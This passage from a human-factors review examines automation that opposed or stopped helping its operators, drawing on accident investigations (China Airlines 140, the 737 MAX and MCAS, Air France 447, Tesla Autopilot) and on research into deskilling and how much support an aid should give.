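Bennett and colleagues attribute the negative scores to teamwork, but the prediction assumes that one player's misses are unrelated to the other's. If some balls are hard for both players, as is probably the case, a pair would score below zero even if the players never got in each other's way. The comparison between collaborating and competing pairs is more informative because the same players faced the same kinds of balls in both conditions.

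#### How the players moved

Collaborating players spread out, and each covered part of the screen. Competing players stayed closer together and followed each other's movements, so they often chased the same balls. Pairs whose movements matched more of the time missed more balls. Both strategies also appeared with the program, but less strongly.

One explanation is that the program responded only to the balls, so a person who moved left to leave the right side to their partner gained little if the program also followed a ball to the left. One of the program's three versions kept away from the person's paddle when they were collaborating, but this made no significant difference to the results. People may also have made less effort to cooperate with a machine. Some participants knew that their partner was a program and others had been told only that they would play with another player, but this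 didn't affect performance either.

The experiment changed the machine's stated goal more than its behaviour. Two of the three versions of the machine played the same way under every set of instructions, whereas the selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma experiments acted on their rival goals. Only the instructions and the scoreboard encouraged people to compete, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too weak. The results show that calling a machine an opponent has little effect on the joint result, but they do not show what happens when a machine tries to win. The human pairs are a better guide to that, because both players could act on the rivalry, and it lowered their joint result by more than a ball.

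## Accidents in which automation opposed its operators or stopped helping them

In the experiments, researchers decided when a machine would work against someone. Nobody decides this for equipment in service, but some aircraft systems have opposed their pilots, and others have stopped helping just as the pilots' work became harder. Flight recorders and vehicle logs show several of these cases second by second. Investigators use these records to look for causes, not to classify machines as cooperative or uncooperative, so the labels are an interpretation of their findings.

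### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

The horizontal stabiliser and the elevators, both on the tail, raise and lower an A300's nose. The stabiliser is the small rear wing, the whole of which can tilt slowly to keep the aircraft in balance. Pilots call this trimming. The elevators are hinged flaps along the stabiliser's back edge that move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. Tilting the stabiliser by one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators by one degree.

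While flying the approach by hand, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits under the thrust lever and makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb.

| Local time | What happened | What the crew could see or feel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20:14:05 | The first officer triggers the lever at about 1,070 feet, and thrust rises | The mode display changes to "go around", and the captain points this out |
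| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots switches on both autopilots | The same display, with no clear mention of the autopilots on the voice recording |
| Next 18 seconds | The first officer pushes the wheel forward while the stabiliser tilts from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit | A heavy control wheel, and trim wheels turning in a dark cockpit |
| 20:14:49 | The first officer switches off the autopilots, but the stabiliser stays at 12.3° | The nose still won't go down |
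| 20:14:57 | The wing meets the air at too steep an angle, and an automatic protection against stalling adds thrust, which pushes the nose up further | A message that the thrust has latched |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward | The aircraft climbs anyway |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | The nose rises to 53° and the speed collapses |
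| 20:15:45 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

Once they were on, the autopilots followed the go-around program and commanded a climb while the crew were trying to land. The first officer's push overrode the autopilots, but only on the elevators. Airbus had provided this override so that a pilot could regain control from a malfunctioning autopilot. The override did not stop the automatic trimming, so the stabiliser kept tilting the other way. For a few seconds the two effects cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, which hid the conflict until the stabiliser had almost no travel left.

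The captain warned the first officer twice more about the go-around mode, but neither pilot managed to leave it. They probably pressed the button for landing mode, which would not work unless they selected other modes first. The first officer also appears to have used the trim switch three times, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

The A300 had no warning that the pilot and the autopilot were giving opposite commands. Airbus had originally designed a sound to play whenever the stabiliser moved. When the British regulator asked for it to play less often during automatic landings, Airbus removed it from all automatic flight.

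The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, including the position of the lever, an unclear manual, and the crew's poor coordination and poor understanding of the autopilot. It also compared the recorded stabiliser movement with a computer simulation and concluded that the flight computers had worked as designed. The autopilots were therefore not broken under the earlier four-question test. They opposed the crew, because they had a part in the task and added to the crew's work. They were not programmed to hinder anyone, but having a different target from the crew was enough to cause the opposition, as in Jarrassé and colleagues' simulation of two people moving one object.

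In most modes other than go-around, a force of 15 kilograms on the wheel switched the autopilot off. Three similar conflicts between pilots and autopilots had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that extended the rule to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when its flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that, with the modification, the autopilots would have switched off when the first officer pushed on the wheel. France's regulator made the modification mandatory four months after the accident. It did not apply below 400 feet, where a pilot who held the wheel forward could still produce the same conflict.

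### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that started again after each correction

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than US rules allow. To support the pilot, Boeing added MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser nose-down to restore the required feel.

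The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), set out the fault in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It worked in four steps:

1. Two vanes on the aircraft measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS used only one of them, and on both flights that one gave a false high reading.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, a high reading made MCAS tilt the stabiliser nose-down. It moved the stabiliser by a set amount, however far the stabiliser had already tilted.
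3. The pilot could interrupt this by pressing the electric trim switch, which tilted the stabiliser back.
4. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down again.

A press of any length reset the software, so even a one-second tap of the switch allowed it to make another full movement. If the pilot's corrections were smaller than the software's movements, the stabiliser ended each cycle further nose-down than before. Eventually the elevators could no longer compensate.

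On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 21° higher than the right one. MCAS began activating repeatedly at 06:25:27 local time, about five minutes after take-off, when the flaps came up. It activated 21 times over the next five and a quarter minutes. The captain responded with the trim switch, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units (lower is more nose-down). At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over.

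| Time | MCAS trims nose-down for | Trim reading afterwards | First officer trims nose-up for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 1 second, then 4 seconds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

In these four rounds MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for 10. The first officer also pulled on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds (about 30 to 42 kilograms). The recording stopped at 06:31:54. MCAS followed the same rules under both pilots, so whether the aircraft stayed level depended on how long each pilot held the switch.

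Very little in the cockpit pointed to MCAS. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. A message that the two vanes disagreed would have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's pilot manual and training had not mentioned MCAS.

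The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the three rules that caused the cycle.

| Original rule | Changed rule |
| --- | --- |
| MCAS acts on one vane | MCAS compares both and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Releasing the trim switch resets MCAS | MCAS acts once, and can act again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
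| Each activation moves the stabiliser by a set amount | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |

Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down false stabiliser commands from the flight computers, made the disagreement message standard, and revised or added eight emergency procedures. US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again.

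A false sensor reading made MCAS act, and that alone would count as a malfunction. After the first movement, however, every repetition followed the reset rule, which the engineers had written for what to do when a pilot trims, so MCAS was opposing the pilots once they resisted. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this single mistake in the reset rule turned a pilot aid into a highly hazardous function. That is a slight overstatement, since even one false movement of the stabiliser is a serious distraction just after take-off, but it's a fair summary of why the pilots lost control.

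### Air France 447: support that ended as the work got harder

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigator, the BEA, attributed the crash in its *Final Report* (2012) to a chain of events that began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings temporarily disagreed.

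The captain had left the cockpit for a rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to what Airbus calls alternate law, in which the flight computers warn of a stall but no longer prevent one. At 02:10:16 one of the pilots said they had lost the speeds, and then mentioned alternate law. By then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up sharply. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 02:10:51. The aircraft hit the sea at about 02:14:28.

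The pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected and that the speeds were wrong, and they could hear the stall warning, but the A330 did not directly display the angle of attack. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither pilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. This fits what Novstrup and colleagues call automation surprise.

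Under the four-question test, the autopilot was limited rather than uncooperative, because it had lost the airspeed readings it depends on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers reacted "as designed" when they rejected the inconsistent readings and disengaged the autopilot. The autopilot also announced that it had stopped, as Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact requires.

From the pilots' side, though, the pattern resembled Prinzel and colleagues' reversed loop. The autopilot flew during the quiet part of the night and gave back the controls when the crew had a problem to work out, in turbulence and at an altitude where they had little practice flying by hand. They lost the stall protection at the same moment, so a handling error could do more harm.

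The aircraft still measured its pitch and engine thrust, and pilots who lose their airspeed readings learn to hold suitable values of both until the readings return. An autopilot could in principle do the same for a minute while the crew work out what has happened. It is hard to say whether that would be safer, because an autopilot that carries on with bad data can also mislead a crew, and disconnecting at least makes the problem obvious. But if such a mode was feasible, the ice triggered the sudden handover only because the designers had chosen to make the autopilot disconnect when it lost airspeed data.

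### Driver assistance that disengaged just before impact

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated it after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles and reports that Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact.

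In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), the car travels 240 metres in that time, but less than 30 metres between Autopilot switching off and the impact. That leaves the driver less than a second, in which they can do almost nothing useful. A separate collision warning sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking came on in about half.

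NHTSA had more detailed data for eleven crashes. None of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all of them had their hands on the wheel. In nine crashes, the car gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and in four it gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use. The system was checking for hands on the wheel, and an inattentive driver can easily keep them there.

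NHTSA made no finding on whether the late disengagement was intended to shift blame to the driver, and it counted these as Autopilot crashes even though Autopilot had technically switched off. The disengagement did not cause the crashes, since the cars were already about to hit something. The handover was badly timed, but the eight seconds before it mattered more. If Autopilot could not recognise a parked fire engine in that time, it was limited and not withholding support. The car also did too little to keep the driver ready to step in, which a designer could have fixed more easily.

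NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (April 2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 of the 109, it was at least five seconds.

Another finding in the same analysis is probably better evidence of uncooperative behaviour. When a driver turned the wheel to adjust the car's position, Autopilot resisted, and if the driver persisted, its steering function switched off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, pausing their lane centring and then resuming it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

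Switching off the automated steering did not switch off the speed control. In 55 crashes from the detailed part of the analysis, the driver seemed to have cancelled the steering through their own input without realising it, while the car kept its speed. Forty-three of these crashes came less than five seconds later. The drivers were often inattentive too, and the investigators inferred from vehicle data that they had not noticed the change, so the numbers don't show how often the design alone would cause a crash.

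Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that the system's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for driver assistance that needs constant supervision.

### Sensor faults, poor training and confusing displays

One could object that these accidents had ordinary causes and that calling the machines uncooperative adds nothing, and the investigators give good support for this. The US investigator, the NTSB, found that the false reading on the Ethiopian flight came from a vane that had broken off, most likely when it hit a bird. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB as arguing that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the contribution of MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

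The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same false reading on another flight, and that crew stopped the repeated trimming by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. A different crew response could therefore have prevented the crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the final investigation listed nine contributing factors, and that Boeing's factors alone would not have caused the crash.

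The automation can still be called uncooperative when other factors contributed, because an accident can have several necessary causes. A sensor fault determines the data the machine holds about the aircraft, but a separate rule determines how the machine responds when a pilot then moves the controls the other way. On the A300 and the 737 MAX, that rule was to continue. The remedies support treating this as a separate problem. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and also limited how often and how far it could act. The A300 modification changed only what happens when a pilot pushes hard, and left the go-around lever, the display and the manual as they were.

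The FAA also did not rely on training alone. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. A crew's recovery from automation that seemed to work against them is not a reason to leave the automation unchanged.

The label "uncooperative" is much less informative for Air France 447 and the last-second disengagements. In those cases the machines no longer had the information or ability to help, and the label could wrongly suggest that they did. As in the other cases, though, engineers had to choose how the machine would stop doing its part of the work. If nobody makes that choice deliberately, the machine still stops in some way, usually the one that was simplest to program.

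Accident reports can't show how often automation opposes its operators or stops helping them. Investigators study flights that ended badly, and conflicts that crews resolved often leave little trace. NHTSA says that Tesla doesn't learn of every crash involving Autopilot, because its cars mostly report those in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbag deployments. The reports are good evidence that a particular rule can kill people, but they are a poor basis for comparing the accident rates of cooperative and uncooperative designs.

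### Warning signs for a safety assessor

Assessors could find most of these problems before an accident, in a simulator or in records of ordinary use. Automation that opposes its operators is not necessarily defective, since some aircraft limit their pilots' commands on purpose. The signs below are reasons to look more closely.

- The machine keeps acting after the operator has opposed it. The assessor can hold an opposing input for half a minute and record everything the machine moves, including controls that the operator isn't touching. On the A300 this would have revealed the stabiliser.
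- A correction by the operator resets the machine. Testers should try short, hesitant corrections as well as firm ones, because a test pilot who always trims fully would have kept the MAX level.
- Repeated actions add up with no limit. The machine should stop while the operator can still counter it with the ordinary controls.
- The same input by the operator has different effects in different modes. On the A300, pushing the wheel could assist the autopilot while it was capturing the approach path and started a conflict in go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought this might have misled the crew.
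- A control stops working without saying so. The Nagoya crew's trim switch had no effect, and nothing in the cockpit told them why.
- Switching the machine off leaves its last action in place. The A300's stabiliser was still almost fully nose-up after the autopilots were off, so the conflict outlasted its cause.
- Support ends under the same conditions that make the operator's work harder. The assessor can list every event that disconnects the machine and ask how busy the operator would be at that moment. The time between the disconnection and the latest useful response should be longer than a surprised person needs.
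- Part of the support ends and the rest continues. A driver who feels the car holding its speed may reasonably assume that it is still steering.
- The check on the operator's attention measures something else, such as hands resting on a wheel.
- A warning can stop while the danger is still growing. At Nagoya the stall warning sounded for two seconds and then went silent, apparently because the aircraft was now so slow that the computer treated the angle of attack as invalid. The aircraft was stalled the whole time.
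- Operators have already had to fight the machine, and a fix exists that few of them have installed. Before Nagoya there had been three such incidents in nine years.

An assessor can check several of these signs with only a log of what the operator and the machine each commanded. The cooperativeness indicator for steering aids could be adapted to such a log. One moment of opposition means little, but 21 reversals in five minutes should worry the assessor.

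## Choosing how much support a machine gives

The pilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice because the autopilot normally did the flying. Designers can't make a system safe just by having the machine do more, because the more it normally helps, the less able its operator may be to cope when it stops.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails.

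An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when taking over. This operator can't easily tell whether a swinging reading means the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

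Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

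Operators also can't stay ready by watching. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She based this mainly on what psychologists knew about skill and attention. Later experimenters tested the idea by giving people different amounts of automation and then taking it away.

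### What more automation costs when it fails

Researchers say an aid has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage of a task, or if it also covers later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) compared aids with three degrees of automation on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The 56 participants, all engineering students, had to identify faults, order repairs and control the affected part by hand until it was repaired.

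One group of 14 students had no aid. A second group's aid named the fault, a third group's aid also listed the right actions, and a fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the student approved. Everyone completed five 40-minute blocks. The aids ran only in blocks 2 to 4 and gave their first wrong diagnosis at the end of block 4.

| | Names the fault | Also lists actions | Also carries them out |
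| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control in block 5 compared with block 1 | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

The most automated aid was the most useful while it worked, but it was also the only aid whose users did not get better at manual control with practice. The evidence for this skill loss is fairly weak, because the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the other two aided groups. The students also diagnosed faults by hand equally well afterwards, whichever aid they had used. But they had used the aids for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that the loss could be larger over months or years.

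The wrong diagnosis misled some students with each of the three aids. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 misjudged the fault, although the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misjudged the same fault. Seven of the 18 had not checked everything they needed to, which is complacency, or monitoring automation too little because it usually works. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it did not, so some who missed it had probably looked at the numbers without taking them in.

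In a second experiment, 88 students used only the most automated aid, and half of them saw it fail at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. After the early failure, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the students kept checking almost everything. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Staging a few failures in training might make operators less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis without making the aid less reliable in service.

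In 2014 Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The experiments had measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means results always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means they always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

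| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. It was stronger in the six experiments that compared aids that only interpret information with aids that also choose an action. In those experiments, the agreement was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for manual performance afterwards. Only two of the six measured the latter, and both came from Manzey's group, so the −0.90 is much less certain than its size suggests.

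Rankings show the direction of the trade-off but not its size, so a designer also needs to know how often the automation fails. Suppose a simple aid saves 1 unit of effort an hour and loses 50 with each failure, while a more automated one saves 2 units an hour and loses 400 with each failure. If both fail $f$ times an hour, the more automated aid is better when $2 - 400f > 1 - 50f$, which means fewer than one failure in 350 hours. Bainbridge's argument makes this harder to apply, because the loss from a failure isn't fixed. An operator who hasn't had to take over for 5,000 hours will probably do it worse than one who took over last week.

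### Students and professional operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most participants in the 18 experiments were students, who may have had only a few hours of training. They selected the four experiments with other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and added their own with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Most of the correlations in these five experiments were zero. In the nuclear experiment, more automation was associated with better situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

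They also describe how several airlines wrote policies based on a fixed ladder of automation levels and later dropped those policies. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a ladder.

These are good reasons not to predict how a control room crew will perform from experiments on students. The experiments provide less evidence about failures, because only one of the five measured how well people worked by hand after the automation stopped. A zero in the table means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

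Jamieson and Skraaning published a process control experiment in 2019 that they said contradicted the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness poorly. They added that it may have had too little data to detect the effect, and that the operators' ratings supported the effect. They still saw the experiment as a reason to do more research in realistic settings.

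Designers can reasonably expect the trade-off, but they have to measure its size in tests with the people who will use the system. Those tests should include a failure that the operators don't expect.

### Endoscopists who lose AI support

Machine support can also be tested outside the simulator, in hospitals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software now marks suspicious spots on the live video.

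*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

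The software may not have caused the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the endoscopists may have been busier. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. Differences in patients or season could also have contributed.

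Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps include adenomas and some other growths.)

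| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Once the analysis allowed for who did each colonoscopy, the less experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were practically the same as before it was introduced (odds ratio 1.03). Without this adjustment, the group misleadingly appears to have kept part of its gain, because the three members with the lowest detection rates at the start each did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

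The study could still have missed a real loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval puts the final detection rate between roughly 23% and 31%, so a fall of 5 points from the original 28.3% would fit the data. The less experienced endoscopists were on average about 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

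The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once endoscopists stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

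Neither study shows what an endoscopist loses. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the screen when detection software was on. An endoscopist who keeps this habit when working without the software still has the skill and may only need a reminder to search the whole picture, but one who has become worse at recognising adenomas needs practice.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But there were only six of them, and the study used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

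In a stronger design, researchers would randomly choose which endoscopists get the software, then have both groups work without it at the same time. Busier clinics, the season and growing experience would then affect both groups alike.

### A break-even rule for a single piece of help

A designer also has to decide when an aid should act. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each email, the program estimated how likely the user was to want this help and acted only if the expected value of acting was higher than that of doing nothing.

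Let $p$ be the chance that the help is right. Measured against no help, the operator gains $G$ if it is right and loses $L$ if it is wrong. The average benefit is $pG - (1-p)L$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose an aid tunes the radio for a pilot. A correct frequency saves 1 unit of effort, and a wrong one adds 4, because the pilot has to notice the mistake, find the right frequency and repeat the call. The threshold is $4/(1+4) = 0.8$. An aid that is right 9 times in 10 saves an average of 0.5 units per call, while one that is right 7 times in 10 adds 0.5, so the pilot would be better off without it.

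A quick check lowers the threshold. If the pilot glances at the frequency before speaking and catches three out of four mistakes with almost no time or effort, the average loss from a wrong frequency falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. If the time and effort of each glance count as a loss of 0.1 units, the threshold is 0.55. But checks may work less well than designers hope. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the students with an aid caught its wrong diagnosis in 24 of 42 cases. At that rate, the loss would fall only to about 1.7 and the threshold to 0.63, even if checking took no time or effort.

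The same numbers help explain complacency. If the aid is right 99 times in 100, a glance saves 3 units once in 100 calls, an average of 0.03 per call, but each glance uses 0.1. A pilot who stops checking is therefore making a sensible choice on each call.

Horvitz's program could also ask the user first. Suppose that the question makes the pilot 0.2 units worse off whatever the answer, and that the pilot always answers correctly. The aid should then do nothing when $p$ is below 0.2, ask when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking when $p$ is above 0.95. A busy pilot may answer late or not at all, which makes asking less useful.

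The rule can also account for lost practice. If $S$ is the operator's loss from missing practice each time the aid helps, the threshold becomes $(L+S)/(G+L)$. With $S = 0.5$, the radio aid would have to be right 90% of the time. If $S$ is larger than $G$, the threshold is above 1, and the aid should leave the task to the operator even when its answer is certain to be right. Nobody can measure $S$ well, because lost practice harms the operator only when the aid stops, but leaving $S$ out assumes that practice has no value.

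### Limiting support without becoming uncooperative

Under the four-question test, an aid that could do a job but leaves it to the operator is withholding support. But an operator who knows about this limit and can lift it is much better off than a pilot whose autopilot disengages during radio calls without indicating why. The table compares four ways to set such a limit and how each can go wrong.

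| Limit | What the operator keeps practising | How it can become uncooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial help | The part of the task that the aid leaves | The aid leaves only the hardest part |
| Fading help | More of the task as skill grows | Help shrinks without notice, or on a bad day |
| Scheduled manual practice | The whole task, some of the time | Practice falls in a busy period |
| Options instead of actions | Choosing and acting | The operator has no time to choose |

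#### Partial help

Wada describes a parking aid that turned the steering wheel towards the right path while the driver steered. Eighteen people who rarely drove parked in a simulator, in three groups of six with strong, weak or no assistance. Both assisted groups followed the path more closely with the aid than before, and still did so in the first trials after it was switched off. Only the group with strong assistance was still significantly better when drivers chose their own starting point.

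The study shows that beginners, at least, can learn while a machine helps them. It doesn't show that partial help preserves an expert's skill, and the drivers always parked in the same space.

#### Fading help

An aid that fades its help does less as the operator improves. The drifting-cursor formula gives a simple way to do this. With an effort penalty of 2, the pilot has to cancel $4/(w+2)$ units of drift, where $w$ is the weight on the pilot's burden, so lowering $w$ as the pilot improves leaves more of the drift for the pilot to cancel.

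| Weight $w$ | Drift left to the pilot |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 2.0 |

The designer could lower the weight by one step after each session in which the pilot kept the cursor close to the target, and raise it again after a poor one. The aid should display the current setting, or the pilot may mistake the extra drift for a fault.

Wada argues that matching a task's difficulty to a person's skill improves learning, and cites studies of economical driving and of training to use a prosthetic hand. Some rehabilitation robots train patients by opposing them, pushing them away from the target, which makes their errors larger. This seems to help patients who are already fairly skilled, but Wada considers it unsuitable for cars, because drivers need the aid during real journeys and must not drive worse while they learn.

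#### Scheduled manual practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies as well.

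The Polish study raises a doubt about mixing assisted and unassisted work. After the software arrived, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies without it, and detection in those procedures fell. If the software caused the decline, doing nearly half of the procedures without it was not enough to prevent that.

Practicing without the AI on real patients can also mean missing polyps. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp in about 8 more colonoscopies per 100 with the AI than before they had it. If they did one colonoscopy in five without it, they would find a polyp in roughly 1.5 fewer per 100 overall. Software that waited until the endoscopist had finished a section of the bowel to show what it had marked might give them practice and feedback while still catching missed polyps. It would take longer, and researchers would have to test whether endoscopists search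 less carefully when they know a second look is coming.

#### Options instead of actions

When an aid offers options, the operator still makes the choice. The meta-analysis found that failures start to do more harm at roughly this level of support. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Wrong information hurt the pilots' decisions, but less when the aid only described the ice than when it also recommended what to do.

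This protection is limited, since 6 of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault still followed its wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge adds that people who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. A list of options with the evidence for each should therefore be better than a single recommendation that the operator only has to approve.

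Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly.

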